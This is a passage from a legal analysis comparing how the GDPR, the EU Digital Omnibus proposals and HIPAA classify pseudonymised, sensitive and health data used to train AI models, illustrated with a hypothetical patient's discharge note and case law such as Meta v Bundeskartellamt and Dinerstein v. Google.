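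The assessor has to remove everything relating to the person, which may be more than one row. If Mr Harlow's own file mentions his wife's illness, that remark has to be removed too. The Board does not say how large a difference in belief counts as "significantly different", whereas differential privacy sets a numerical limit on how much one record can change a release. If the organisation has deleted the original data and cannot run the comparison, it can instead show that an observer could have reached the same conclusion from general knowledge or from data about the wider population.

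### The coded discharge note

Suppose the EU hospital wants to share its discharge notes for research. It replaces Mrs Harlow's name, address and record number with a code and keeps the code list itself:

> Patient K-5820, aged 91. Admitted 14 March 2026. Diagnosis: Erdheim–Chester disease. Wife of the town's former mayor.

The coded notes are personal data for the hospital, which can look up the code. Destroying the list of codes would not change that, because the hospital could still identify the patient by her diagnosis. The hospital therefore needs a legal basis for coding the notes and for sending them out, and when it collects patients' data, it has to tell them that research institutes may receive it.

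Whether the note is personal data for an independent institute depends on whether the institute itself can identify the person described. The institute knows which hospital sent the note, so it probably knows which town the mayor governed. A short search then leads to Mrs Harlow, so the note is personal data for the institute as well. The note arguably isn't pseudonymised, because the additional information that identifies her is public and the hospital cannot keep it separately.

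If the hospital deletes the remark about the mayor, the result is less certain. The record is still likely to be the only one in the file with that diagnosis, so it fails the No Record Isolation criterion. The institute has to ask whether it could connect the record to her. Confidentiality law forbids the hospital's staff from telling the institute her name. A contractual promise not to identify patients helps only a little. If a newspaper has reported on her illness, the institute could find the report, and the record is personal data. If only her family and friends know, the record is probably anonymous for an institute that keeps the file secure.

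In the Board's example, an outsider could identify a person only if they knew that person was in the table. Here the diagnosis is so rare that any reader who has heard about her illness would recognise her, even without knowing she was in the table.

The hospital could go further and give her age as "85 or over", her admission as "first quarter of 2026" and her diagnosis as "blood disorder". If dozens of other patients in the file have the same three values, the record no longer singles her out.

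| Copy sent out | Hospital | Independent institute | Contractor acting for the hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name, address and record number replaced by a code | Personal | Personal | Personal |
| Remark about the mayor also deleted | Personal | Depends on what the institute could find out | Personal |
| Age, date and diagnosis also made less precise | Personal while the hospital has the code list | Probably anonymous | Personal while the hospital has the code list |

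The last two rows apply only to her record, but the institute receives a whole file. Under the draft, a dataset is anonymous only if the risk of identification is insignificant for every person in it. If one other patient's note can still be traced to a name, the institute must treat the entire file as personal data unless it handles that note separately.

### The proposal to amend Article 4(1)

On 19 November 2025 the European Commission proposed writing the relative view into the definition of personal data. If an organisation could not identify the person, the information would not become personal data for that organisation merely because a potential later recipient could. The proposal would also have let the Commission adopt binding acts on when pseudonymised data stops being personal for certain organisations.

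On 10 February 2026 the Board and the EDPS adopted a joint opinion that supported some parts of the package but firmly opposed the new definition, according to the legal news site Lexgo. They argued that a definition "should say what personal data is, instead of what it is not", as the IAPP reported, and that the negative wording would probably increase legal uncertainty. They also thought the Commission should not decide by implementing act what is no longer personal data, because that determines the scope of data protection law. White quotes the head of the EDPS, Wojciech Wiewiórowski, as saying the changes "would significantly narrow the concept of personal data".

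The member states were also unconvinced. The first compromise, the Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), published on 20 February, dropped the new definition. According to a Council note, a June draft covered the matter in a separate article on pseudonymisation, including what happens when coded data goes to a third party able to identify people. That draft failed, and so did an attempt to reach agreement on 7 October. The governments' ambassadors settled on a position on 21 October. Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it, according to Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026), a report for the German site netzpolitik.org.

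The Council's position keeps the current definition of personal data and adds wording on pseudonymisation and on when a person is identifiable, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026). Rijo's *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* (2026) describes the same text as a "relative definition of personal data" with a new article on pseudonymisation. Rudl writes that the Council only appears to leave the definition unchanged. The likeliest explanation for these differing accounts is that Article 4(1) stays as it is and the provisions around it include some of the relative view.

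The European Parliament has yet to adopt a position. The draft report by its two lead negotiators, Aura Salla and Marina Kaljurand, left the Commission's definition untouched, but according to Barczentewicz this was because it covered only what the two could agree on quickly. Tar (2026), in *EU digital reform shouldn't amend personal data definition, says key lawmaker*, reported on 1 July that Kaljurand said the reform should not amend the definition at all. Members then tabled more than 1,000 amendments to the package. Barczentewicz thought Parliament was unlikely to adopt a position before February 2027, and Rudl also gives February as the expected date.

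Supporters of the change want companies to be able to tell from the text of the law whether it applies to them. The D9+ business federations (2026), which represent employers in eleven EU countries, wrote of the Council's decision to drop the definition in February: "This is not a good idea." The International Center for Law & Economics, a US research organisation, also wants the law to state the relative view (Truth on the Market, *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee*, 2026). Otherwise a company may have to comply with the GDPR for files in which it will never recognise anyone.

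Barczentewicz also supports the amendment, but calls the fight over it mostly symbolic because the Board's draft guidelines already accept that whether data is personal depends on who holds it. He cares more about the Commission's power to adopt binding acts. He finds the Board's guidance too vague to use, and thinks a company that follows a Commission act should be strongly presumed to have complied. His criticism of the guidance is fair, since the draft never says how small an "insignificant" risk is. However, a binding act would move a decision about the scope of a fundamental right from the legislature and the courts to the Commission.

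EDRi, a European network of digital rights groups, welcomed the Council's deletions in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). It is concerned that people in pseudonymised datasets often remain identifiable once companies share the data and compare it with other sources. This objection is strongest against the Commission's sentence about later recipients, which seems to do more than restate the case law. Suppose the institute can't identify Mrs Harlow but plans to sell its file to an insurer that can. Under the SRB judgment, the file is personal data for that sale, and indirectly for the institute, which would need a legal basis to sell it. Under the Commission's wording, the institute could argue that it was selling anonymous data, and only the insurer would have duties to her.

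The current rule can also keep useful data from being shared. "Cannot be ruled out" is a demanding test for a small institute that doesn't know what its recipients know, and an honest one may decide not to share at all. A narrower amendment could address this by asking what the sender knew or should have known about the recipient, without changing the definition.

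## Special categories of data under the GDPR

For some kinds of personal data, a legal basis under Article 6 of the GDPR is not enough. Article 9(1) prohibits processing them unless the controller also meets one of ten exceptions. The prohibition covers:

- data revealing racial or ethnic origin, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, or trade union membership
- genetic data
- biometric data used to identify a person uniquely
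- data concerning health
- data concerning a person's sex life or sexual orientation

Article 4 defines *genetic data* as personal data about inherited or acquired genetic characteristics that give unique information about a person's physiology or health, usually obtained by analysing a biological sample. It defines *biometric data* as personal data that results from "specific technical processing" of a person's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics and allows or confirms their unique identification, such as a fingerprint template.

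*Data concerning health* is personal data about someone's physical or mental health, including the care they receive, that reveals something about their state of health. The Court of Justice has interpreted the term broadly since 2003, when it ruled in the case of Bodil Lindqvist, a Swedish church volunteer who had published web pages about her fellow parishioners. One page mentioned that a colleague had injured her foot and was working half-time on medical grounds, which the Court held was health data.

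Mrs Harlow's diagnosis is health data. So are her admission date, which shows that she needed hospital care, and her record number, because Recital 35 includes numbers that identify a patient for health purposes. Her age and address would be ordinary personal data in a telephone directory, but in a discharge note they identify her as the patient.

### What the list leaves out

Bank details, salaries, passwords and location histories are not special category data, although people regard them as sensitive and a stolen bank password could do more damage than a leaked record of union membership. The Article 9 list is meant more to prevent discrimination and persecution than financial loss. The GDPR protects this other information through its general rules, for example by requiring security that matches the risk.

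An ordinary document can contain special category data. A bank statement, for example, may show union dues, a monthly gift to a mosque and a payment to a fertility clinic.

Article 10 allows a controller to process data about criminal convictions and offences only under the control of official authority, or where EU or national law authorises the processing and provides safeguards. In 2021 the Court applied Article 10 to the penalty points that Latvian drivers receive for traffic offences. The exceptions in Article 9 don't apply to this data. For example, if a man writes on his public blog that he is a Catholic and once went to prison for fraud, Article 9's exception for data a person has manifestly made public can cover his religion, but Article 10 has no equivalent exception for his conviction.

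### Consent, publicity and research

Most of the ten exceptions cover settings such as employment law, emergencies, court cases and public health. The EU hospital relies on the medical care exception to treat Mrs Harlow. Developers who want to train a model usually consider three others.

Explicit consent requires the person to agree to one or more specified purposes, and they can withdraw it at any time. This is workable for a study that recruits 500 patients but not for a web crawl.

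**Data the person has manifestly made public.** The exception applies only if the person the data describes published it. If Mrs Harlow writes about her illness on an open blog, the exception covers that post, but not a report in the local newspaper or a mention by her daughter on a public page. The Court also interprets the exception narrowly for people's own statements. Maximilian Schrems, an Austrian privacy campaigner, spoke about his sexual orientation at a public panel discussion. In October 2024 the Court held that this did not allow Meta to process other data about his orientation, which it had collected elsewhere, to personalise advertising.

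The GDPR allows special category data to be processed for scientific research if EU or national law provides for it, the processing is proportionate, and safeguards such as pseudonymisation are in place. German federal law, for example, lets researchers use such data without consent if their interests substantially outweigh those of the people the data describes. Recital 159 interprets research broadly to include privately funded work and technological development, so a company may qualify, but it is much less clear that training a general-purpose chatbot for sale would.

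Article 9(4) also lets member states add conditions for genetic, biometric and health data, so hospitals in three countries that pool their notes to train one model may have to satisfy three sets of conditions.

### How inference widens the categories

Three judgments of the Court's Grand Chamber have rejected a narrow reading of Article 9. The wording seems to invite that reading because data must "reveal" a political opinion but "concern" health or sexual orientation, and "concern" suggests a more direct link.

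In *OT* (2022), the head of a body active in environmental protection challenged a Lithuanian ethics commission's finding that he had broken the law by not declaring his private interests. The law required this declaration from the heads of organisations that received public money, and the commission published much of each declaration online. The form asked for the name of the declarant's spouse, cohabitee or partner.

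The Court held that publishing a partner's name can reveal the sexual orientation of both people. The form does not mention sexual orientation, but a reader can infer it through what the Court called "an intellectual operation involving comparison or deduction". The judges reasoned that Article 9 aims to give stronger protection to data whose processing can seriously interfere with fundamental rights, and that distinguishing direct from indirect disclosure would undermine that aim.

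**Meta v Bundeskartellamt (2023).** Meta collected data on Facebook users' activity on other websites and apps, through tools such as embedded "Like" buttons, and linked it to their accounts. In 2019, Germany's competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt, prohibited Meta from doing this without users' consent. The German court that heard Meta's challenge asked whether data about visits to sites such as gay dating services, political party websites and health pages counted as special category data.

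In Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt (2023), the Court of Justice held that data about a person's website visits falls under Article 9 if it allows someone to learn information in one of the special categories, whether or not that information is correct and whether or not the company wanted to know it. For example, a journalist who reads a far-right party's website for work may appear to support the party, and Article 9 covers the data even though that conclusion is wrong. The Court also held that visiting a website does not manifestly make the visit public. Clicking a button such as "Like" or "Share" does so only if the user has knowingly chosen settings that open the information to an unlimited number of people.

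For training data, the most important part of the judgment is its ruling on mixed datasets. When a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and cannot separate the items at the time of collection, the prohibition applies to the whole set if it contains at least one sensitive item and no exception applies.

**Lindenapotheke (2024)** concerned a German pharmacist who used Amazon's marketplace to sell pharmacy-only medicines that needed no prescription. A competitor sued, arguing that the pharmacist was processing health data without customers' explicit consent. The data consisted of each customer's name, delivery address and order.

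The Court held that such orders were health data. It was enough that the medicines were intended for the customer "with a certain degree of probability". Even when a customer buys for someone else, the order may identify that person, for instance through the delivery address. The Court's adviser in the case, Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, had taken the opposite view, because people also buy painkillers for their children or to keep in a cupboard, so any conclusion about the buyer's health would be hypothetical.

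### A photograph, a surname and a post about a protest

The three cases apply easily to some of Mrs Harlow's details. "Wife of the town's former mayor" reveals the sex of her spouse if the reader knows that the former mayor is a man. Under *OT*, the phrase is therefore special category data about both of them, even without the diagnosis above it.

Under Recital 51, photographs count as biometric data only when someone processes them through technical means that allow unique identification. A company that trains a facial recognition program is therefore processing biometric data, but a company that uses the same photographs to train a program to tell cats from people probably is not.

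Photographs can also reveal other special categories, for example by showing a headscarf, a wheelchair or two grooms at their wedding. In its January 2020 guidelines on video surveillance, the European Data Protection Board said that footage of a person in a wheelchair is not special category data by itself, but becomes so if the operator uses it to deduce something about health. That is a sensible rule for a shop's security camera, but it is hard to reconcile with the later ruling in *Meta*, where the company's aim was irrelevant. The two grooms are the clearest of the three examples, because viewers can infer sexual orientation from the picture, as readers could from the partner's name in *OT*.

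Surnames are the hardest case because many carry some information about ethnic origin or religion, but people also get them by marriage, adoption or distant ancestry. The Court has not ruled that a surname alone is special category data. Read literally, "a certain degree of probability" would cover some surnames, and almost any customer list would then fall under the prohibition. The better view is that a surname becomes special category data when someone uses it to infer origin, for example by running a mailing list through software that estimates ethnicity. However, this view makes the classification depend on purpose, which the Court has said doesn't matter.

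Whether a post about a protest contains special category data depends on its content. "Marched against the pension reform today" reveals the writer's political opinion, while "The protest has blocked the ring road again" does not. "Saw Tom at the march" reveals that Tom was there, but he may have been working rather than protesting. If the posts are public, the exception for data that a person has manifestly made public covers the first writer's opinion. It does not cover the information about Tom, because he did not publish it himself.

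### The objection that everything becomes sensitive

These examples support a common complaint about the case law. The law professor Daniel Solove argued in *Data Is What Data Does* (2024) that modern inference makes almost any personal data sensitive, so a separate category of sensitive data no longer makes sense. Shopping baskets suggest pregnancy, and locations suggest religion. If nearly everything falls under Article 9, ordinary businesses are breaking the law every day, and regulators will have to ignore most breaches and choose which to pursue with little guidance from the regulation's text.

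Some officials in the European Commission evidently shared the concern. A draft of the Digital Omnibus that leaked in November 2025 would have limited several of the categories to data that *directly* reveals the protected characteristic, but the published proposal left out this change.

One reply is that the harm is the same however someone learned a fact. An employer who rejects applicants because he thinks they are gay does the same wrong whether he read it on a form or inferred it from a partner's name. If Article 9 covered only explicit statements, companies could avoid it by inferring the same facts from other data, which software can now do easily.

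Defenders of the case law can also point out that each of the three cases involved a short inference, rather than a chain of weak correlations, about a particular person whose name or account was attached to the data. This argument works well for data about partners and pharmacy orders, but it is weaker for browsing histories, which allow a very large number of inferences.

The objection is correct that the Court has not set a usable threshold. "A certain degree of probability" could mean 20% or 90%, and a company can't tell from the judgments which inferences are too remote to count. This is a reason for the Court to set a clearer threshold, perhaps by asking whether a reasonable person would draw the inference from the data. Limiting the categories to direct disclosure would be a much larger change, and would take the Lithuanian declarations outside Article 9.

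### Web-scale collections

A developer who trains a language model on web pages will collect a great deal of special category data, much of it about people who did not publish it themselves. If the collection had ten billion pages, one reviewer spending ten seconds on each, without stopping, would need a little over 3,000 years to check them all.

Software can filter out special category data, but not perfectly. Suppose 1% of 10 billion pages, or 100 million, contain such data, and a filter catches 95% of them. Five million remain. If the filter also wrongly flags 2% of the other pages, the developer discards 198 million pages unnecessarily. A stricter filter would miss fewer sensitive pages but discard more of the others. A filter can also detect only what someone has defined, so it is unlikely to remove every page that mentions a person's wife, even though that can reveal the person's sexual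 orientation.

On a strict reading of the mixed-dataset ruling, a single page about a stranger's illness makes the whole collection unlawful, and no filter can guarantee that every such page is removed. A developer could argue that web pages are separate files, so they are not inseparable in the Court's sense, and the prohibition applies only to the pages that contain sensitive data. This argument is plausible, but the prohibition would still apply to the five million sensitive pages that the filter missed.

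The Court faced a similar question in 2019 about search engines, which index sensitive pages without checking them. In *GC v CNIL* it held that the prohibition applies to a search engine's operator, but only within the operator's "responsibilities, powers and capabilities". In practice, Google had to examine a page only when the person concerned asked it to remove the link. The Court has not yet decided whether the developer of a model is in the same position.

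### The Cologne ruling on Meta's training

In spring 2025 Meta announced that from 27 May it would train its AI models on the public posts of adult Facebook and Instagram users in the EU, unless they objected. The consumer association of North Rhine-Westphalia asked the Higher Regional Court of Cologne for an urgent injunction, which the court refused on 23 May.

The judges accepted that the posts would include special category data. They considered the users who wrote the posts separately from the other people mentioned in them. They found that users who had set their posts to public had manifestly made their own data public, since anyone could read the posts and search engines could find them.

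The court relied on *GC v CNIL* for sensitive data about third parties, which Meta was not looking for and could not pick out of so large a collection. It held that in this situation the prohibition needs "activation", meaning that it takes effect only when the person concerned asks Meta to remove the data. No one in the case had made such a request, so Article 9 did not prevent Meta from using the data.

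The main advantage of the ruling is that it avoids a result the legislature probably never intended. If Article 9 applied in full to every passing mention of sensitive information, nobody could lawfully train a large language model on European web text. The Court of Justice had already adapted the prohibition for search engines, which also could not operate if it applied in full.

The comparison with search engines is weak in two ways. A search engine can remove a link in a day, and the person can check that it is gone. A model has no link to remove, so even the ordinary right to object becomes largely theoretical after training, according to ztfr.eu's *The Digital Omnibus and AI*. People can also find an offending page by searching their own name, but Tom is unlikely ever to learn that a post about him and the march was in a training set, so a protection that depends on his request will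 seldom apply.

Article 9 contains no condition about requests, and the judgment is difficult to reconcile with the mixed-dataset ruling, in which the Court of Justice did not require a request. The exception for public posts is easier to defend. Users who posted in 2012 could not have expected AI training, but Article 9(2)(e) depends on whether they made the data public. Their expectations matter instead when a court weighs the company's legitimate interests.

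The ruling came in urgent proceedings, so it cannot be appealed further, and it does not bind other courts. Only the Court of Justice or the legislature can settle whether activation is the right approach.

### The proposed exception for leftover data

The Digital Omnibus would settle it by adding an exception, Article 9(2)(k), for developing and operating AI systems and models. The conditions are in a new Article 9(5). In the Council of the EU's compromise text of February 2026, they work as follows:

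1. The controller takes technical and organisational measures to avoid collecting or otherwise processing special category data.
2. If it nevertheless identifies such data in its training, testing or validation sets, or in the model, it removes the data.
3. If removal would take disproportionate effort, it protects the data without undue delay, so that the model does not use it to produce outputs and no third party receives it.

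The main example of disproportionate effort in Recital 33 of that text is having to re-engineer a model to remove data it has memorised. The recital also excludes from the exception cases where the special category data is necessary for the purpose of the processing. A developer of a general chatbot who finds Mrs Harlow's note in a web crawl could therefore delete it and carry on. The EU hospital could not use the exception to train a diagnostic tool on the same note, because the training requires the diagnosis. It would need an existing exception, such as consent or research.

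In their joint opinion of February 2026, the European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor accepted the aim of the Commission's draft exception, but wanted the article itself to limit it to incidental and residual data, and safeguards to apply throughout a model's life. The Commission had put that limit in the recital, while the article referred broadly to processing "in the context of" developing and operating AI. A judge may use a recital to interpret an article, but not to override it. The Council presidency later proposed limiting the exception to "incidental and residual processing", according to a note from the Council of the EU.

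The member states included that limit in the position they adopted on 21 October (Council document 14756/26). According to Cornelißen (2026), in *Daten-Omnibus*, sensitive data may be in a training set only if it is incidental and residual, and companies may not collect it on purpose. A company that finds such data must delete it or, where deletion is technically impossible, keep it out of the model's outputs and away from third parties. "Technically impossible" would be a stricter condition than February's "disproportionate effort", if Cornelißen's German paraphrase follows the legal text closely.

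Unlike the Cologne court's approach, the exception would require developers to act without waiting for a request. They would have to take precautions before collecting any data and act on what they find. The weakness is that this second duty covers only data the developer "identifies", so a developer that searches badly will have less to remove than one that searches carefully. The duty to avoid collecting sensitive data should prevent the worst of this, but the February text sets no standard for how good a filter must be.

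Governments and interest groups disagreed about whether the exception was needed. In comments of March 2026, Germany entered a scrutiny reservation on Recital 33, meaning that it had not yet taken a position (Council of the EU, *Consultation on Omnibus VII (GDPR/P2B/ePrivacy) Digital rules*, 2026). AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, argued that AI needs no such privilege because the GDPR's current provisions are sufficient. They are sufficient for a hospital with consenting patients, but for web-scale training they are sufficient only if the Cologne court is right, or if one thinks that training which can't meet the existing exceptions should not happen.

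The exception would lift the prohibition in Article 9, but a developer would still need a legal basis under Article 6. Article 88 bis of the Council's text would confirm that legitimate interests can be that basis for AI. According to *AI* (2026), a statement from noyb, the privacy group that Schrems founded, Article 88 bis requires no material safeguards, since the duties it refers to would apply without it. If so, the conditions for leftover sensitive data would be among the few new limits that the package places on training.

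The February text also does not amend Article 10, which covers data on criminal convictions and offences. A web crawl contains many reports of trials and arrests, and a developer that relied on the new exception to process data about a person's illness would have no equivalent exception for data about that person's conviction.

The February text also has an exception, unrelated to training, for biometric data. It would allow a controller to confirm that people are who they claim to be, provided that they alone control and possess the biometric data or the means needed to check it, as when a phone stores its owner's fingerprint. The Council's version also requires authorisation in EU or national law. The exception would not cover searching a whole database to find out who someone is.

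None of this is law yet. *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (Ströbele Romero, 2026) reported that in early October the political groups in the European Parliament were still far from agreement.

### Using sensitive data to find bias

Sometimes a developer needs special category data to treat people fairly. If a hospital tool that predicts readmissions works worse for patients of one ethnic group, the developer can find this out only by comparing errors across groups, which requires knowing the patients' ethnicity.

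As adopted in 2024, the AI Act, a separate EU regulation, let providers of high-risk systems process special category data where this was strictly necessary to detect and correct bias (Article 10(5)). High-risk systems include many tools for recruitment, credit and medicine. Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, must be inadequate for the task. The provider must restrict access and reuse, keep the data from other parties, record why it needed the data, and delete it once the bias is corrected or the retention period ends. The permission works together with Article 9(2)(g) of the GDPR, the exception for substantial public interest.

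In November 2025 the Commission proposed extending the permission to other AI systems and models, and to deployers as well as providers. It also proposed relaxing the condition from strict necessity to necessity. The Council's negotiating position restored strict necessity, according to SCL's *Council of the EU agrees position to streamline rules on AI*. Parliament and the Council reached a provisional agreement on 7 May 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Parliament and Council of the EU reached provisional agreement*, and the AI part of the Omnibus has been in force since July.

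The wider permission, in a new Article 4a of the AI Act, is useful to the developer of the readmission tool whether or not the tool counts as high-risk. The developer can ask for patients' ethnicity, test for the difference in errors and correct it. The developer cannot keep the ethnicity column to make the predictions more accurate, because the Act does not allow the data to be used to improve accuracy in general.

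## Protected health information under HIPAA

HIPAA has no counterpart to the GDPR's list of special categories. With a few exceptions, it protects the record of a sprained ankle in the same way as the record of a psychiatric admission. Protection depends on whether the record is protected health information (PHI), which HHS defines in three steps in *§ 160.103 Definitions* (2020) of the Code of Federal Regulations.

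1. *Health information* is any spoken or recorded information that relates to someone's past, present or future health, to their care, or to payment for it. It must come from or reach a health care provider, health plan, clearing house, public health authority, employer, life insurer, school or university.
2. *Individually identifiable health information* is the part of this that a provider, plan, clearing house or employer creates or receives. It must identify the person, or give a "reasonable basis to believe" that someone could use it to identify them.
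3. *Protected health information* is individually identifiable health information in any form, including paper and speech, apart from a few exclusions.

The second step expressly includes demographic information, so Mrs Harlow's age and address are PHI in the hospital's files. A bill showing that she owes a cancer clinic $40 is PHI too, because it relates to payment for care.

None of the three steps mentions covered entities. A supermarket's file of staff sick notes could fit the wording, since the second step includes employers, but the Privacy Rule doesn't bind the supermarket.

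The exclusions remove three kinds of record:

- **Employment records** that a covered entity holds as an employer. If a nurse has an operation at the hospital where she works, her surgical notes are PHI, but the sick note in her personnel file is not.
- **Education records** under FERPA, the federal law on student privacy, and certain treatment records of adult and university students.
- **Records of people who died more than 50 years ago.** If Mrs Harlow dies in 2027, the EU hospital's note will stop being personal data about her at once, but the US copy will remain PHI until 2077.

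### The same sentence in a hospital and a chatbot

If Mrs Harlow types "I have Erdheim–Chester disease" into a message on her US hospital's patient portal, the sentence is PHI because the hospital receives it, it concerns her health, and her account identifies her. As with her daughter's upload, the same sentence typed into a consumer chatbot is not PHI, because HIPAA does not bind the company.

But if the hospital hires the same company to run an assistant on its portal, the company is a business associate and the sentence is PHI.

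Other American rules may apply to the consumer chatbot. The Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair or deceptive practices, such as selling health conversations after promising to keep them private, and its Health Breach Notification Rule covers many health apps. Some states go further. Washington's My Health My Data Act, for example, generally requires consent to collect health data beyond what a requested service needs.

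### Logs of visits to a hospital's website

Hospital websites often contain tracking code that reports visits to companies such as Google. In December 2022 HHS issued a bulletin on when this code triggers HIPAA duties. According to Hunton's *Federal Judge Rules That Online Tracking Technologies Guidance Exceeded HHS Authority*, one case in the bulletin was code that links a visitor's IP address to a visit to a public page about a specific health condition or provider.

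HHS and the Federal Trade Commission sent warning letters to 130 hospitals in July 2023, and the American Hospital Association and others sued that November (Holland & Knight, *American Hospital Assn. v. Becerra*, 2024). HHS revised the bulletin in March 2024 so that whether data from a webpage visit was PHI depended on why the person had visited. A student reading about cancer services for a term paper would not generate PHI, but a patient looking for a second opinion on a tumour would.

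In June 2024 the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas, in its *Opinion & Order In American Hospital Association, Et Al v Xavier Becerra* (2024), ruled largely for the hospitals. It based its reasoning on the requirement that individually identifiable health information (IIHI) relate to the individual's own health. ArentFox Schiff's *Federal Court Scales Back HIPAA Online Tracking Technology Guidance* quotes the court's formula: "Identity (Person A) + Query (Condition B) ≠ IIHI (Person A has Condition B)". A hospital doesn't know why someone visits its website, so it cannot tell whether the visit concerns that person's own health.

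The court vacated this part of the HHS OCR bulletin. The ruling concerns public pages that need no login (McDermott Will & Schulte's *Federal Court Invalidates Key Part of HHS OCR Bulletin* (2024)), so a hospital can't rely on it to treat activity on a patient portal as unprotected.

The Court of Justice took nearly the opposite approach in its *Meta* judgment, which held that website visits can be special category data even if the conclusion they suggest is wrong. A log entry showing that someone read the EU hospital's page about Erdheim–Chester disease is therefore probably health data, while the same entry on the US hospital's server is not PHI.

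The Texas court is right that an IP address and a page title don't establish a diagnosis. Its formula works less well for rare diseases, since a large share of the people who look up a clinic for one may be patients. HIPAA's words "relates to" could cover information that makes a diagnosis very likely, but HHS had not limited its rule to such cases.

### Records with extra protection

HIPAA leaves stricter state laws in force, and many states have their own rules for subjects such as HIV or mental health. Federal law gives extra protection to three kinds of record.

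**Psychotherapy notes** are a mental health professional's notes on what was said in a counselling session, if the professional keeps them separate from the rest of the record. eCFR's *§ 164.501 Definitions* excludes medication, session times, test results, and summaries of the diagnosis, symptoms or treatment plan. Most uses of psychotherapy notes require the patient's written authorisation, and a research board cannot waive this requirement. Session notes kept in the main record do not get this extra protection. A hospital could therefore train a model on the summary "moderate depression, improving" under the ordinary rules, but it would need authorisation to use the separate session notes.

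**Substance-use treatment records** have their own regulations, 42 CFR Part 2, which protect patients who seek treatment at federally assisted programmes (HIPAA Journal). These programmes generally need the patient's written consent to disclose a record, even to another doctor, although since 2024 a single consent can cover all future treatment, payment and health care operations. Without consent or a court order, nobody may use the records against the patient in legal proceedings. A hospital that pools its notes for training must identify which notes came from such a programme.

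**Genetic information** is PHI like any other, except that health plans may not use it for underwriting, which includes setting premiums and deciding who is eligible. Issuers of long-term care policies are exempt. The definition covers DNA tests and any disease that has appeared in a person's family, with spouses counted as family. Mrs Harlow's diagnosis is therefore genetic information about Mr Harlow, although the two share no ancestry. A health insurer would break the rule if its pricing model raised his premium because of her illness.

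In April 2024, HHS tried to add protections for reproductive health information with a rule that barred covered entities from disclosing PHI to investigate or punish people over lawful reproductive care. In certain situations, anyone requesting records that might relate to such care had to attest that they would not use them for a prohibited purpose (Reed Smith's *Federal Court Vacates 2024 HIPAA Reproductive Health Privacy Rule* (2025)). Carmen Purl, a Texas doctor, argued that HHS had exceeded its powers and unlawfully limited the reporting of child abuse.

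On 18 June 2025 a federal court in Texas vacated the 2024 HIPAA reproductive health privacy rule nationwide, except for its changes to privacy notices about substance-use records (Sanghvi and Rosati (2025), in *Federal Judge Vacates HIPAA Reproductive Health Care Privacy Rule*). Covered entities had until 16 February 2026 to make those changes, according to Husch Blackwell's *Federal Court Vacates 2024 HIPAA Reproductive Health Privacy Rule*. HIPAA now treats reproductive health records like other PHI.

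### When a hospital or its contractor may train on PHI

Health care operations need no authorisation from patients. Quality improvement counts as health care operations only if the primary purpose of any resulting study is not to obtain "generalizable knowledge". An investigation designed to produce such knowledge is research, which has its own conditions.

The same model can fall on either side of this line. If the hospital trains a model to decide which of its own patients a nurse should telephone after discharge, that is probably operations. If it trains the model mainly to find out whether such predictions work in hospitals generally, that is research. Because the test is the primary purpose, a hospital that later publishes what it learned has not necessarily done research. In either case it should normally use no more PHI than the purpose needs, and a readmissions model rarely needs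 names. (The definition of operations also mentions "training programs", but it means those for students and staff.)

A software firm that serves ten hospitals may combine their records for analyses that relate to those hospitals' operations, if its contracts allow it. HIPAA calls this *data aggregation*. The firm can reasonably argue that this covers training a shared model for the ten hospitals to use, but not training a product that it sells to others. Many firms instead ask the hospitals for permission to de-identify the records. Hospitals can give this permission without consulting patients, because creating de-identified data is a health care operation.

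Research on PHI usually needs either each patient's signed authorisation or a waiver from an institutional review board (an ethics committee) or a privacy board. The board must find that the research poses no more than minimal risk to privacy, and that the researchers could not practicably do it without the waiver or without the PHI. Researchers training a model on the notes of 200,000 past patients can easily show that collecting signatures is impractical, but it is harder for them to show that they need PHI if de-identified notes would train the model equally well.

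The remaining route is the *limited data set*. HHS proposed it in 2002 after hearing concerns that the de-identification standard could hold back research and public health work (Bricker Graydon's *HIPAA Privacy Regulations*). The hospital removes sixteen kinds of direct identifier, including names, street addresses, telephone numbers, record numbers and full-face photographs, but may keep towns, ZIP codes, ages and exact dates. It can then share the data for research, public health or health care operations without authorisation or a waiver.

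A limited data set is still PHI, so the recipient must sign a *data use agreement*. The recipient promises to use the data only as agreed, protect it, report any breach of the agreement, hold its agents to the same terms, and not identify or contact the patients. Even the hospital's own employees need such an agreement to receive a limited data set, according to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH, 2019).

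Mrs Harlow's note would look like this:

> Aged 91, ZIP 036xx. Admitted 14 March 2026. Diagnosis: Erdheim–Chester disease. Wife of the town's former mayor.

The hospital can keep the remark about the mayor because it is not one of the sixteen identifiers, though it should delete the remark if the research doesn't need it. Anyone who reads the note can still identify her in a few minutes, and the only safeguard is the recipient's promise not to. HIPAA lets the hospital share the note on the condition of that promise, but the note remains regulated. Under the European Data Protection Board's draft guidelines, the same promise could not make the note anonymous.

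### *Dinerstein v. Google*

The best-known American lawsuit over training on hospital records involved a limited data set. Under a December 2016 agreement, the University of Chicago gave Google the electronic records of every adult its hospital had treated between January 2010 and June 2016. Google announced the partnership in May 2017, with the aim of predicting patients' medical events, such as readmissions. The records included dates of service and free-text notes, both of which a second hospital in the study, in San Francisco, left out. In return, the university got a perpetual licence to use the trained models for internal, non-commercial research.

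Matt Dinerstein stayed in the Chicago hospital twice in June 2015, carrying a smartphone with Google applications. He argued that Google could identify his records by matching their dates with his phone's location history. He did not allege that Google had done this.

HIPAA gives patients no right to sue, so Dinerstein relied on state law. He claimed that the university had broken the promises in its admission form and privacy notice and had committed consumer fraud. He accused Google of interfering with his contract, and both Google and the university of invading his privacy and unjustly enriching themselves.

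The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois dismissed *Dinerstein v. Google* in 2020 but took one of Dinerstein's arguments about HIPAA seriously. Judge Rebecca Pallmeyer saw nothing in his complaint to suggest that the university had broken the rules on limited data sets or research waivers. However, selling PHI requires patients' authorisation, and the records were plausibly PHI. They contained exact dates, which ruled out HIPAA's safe harbour method of de-identification, and Dinerstein disputed that any expert had properly found the risk of identification to be very small.

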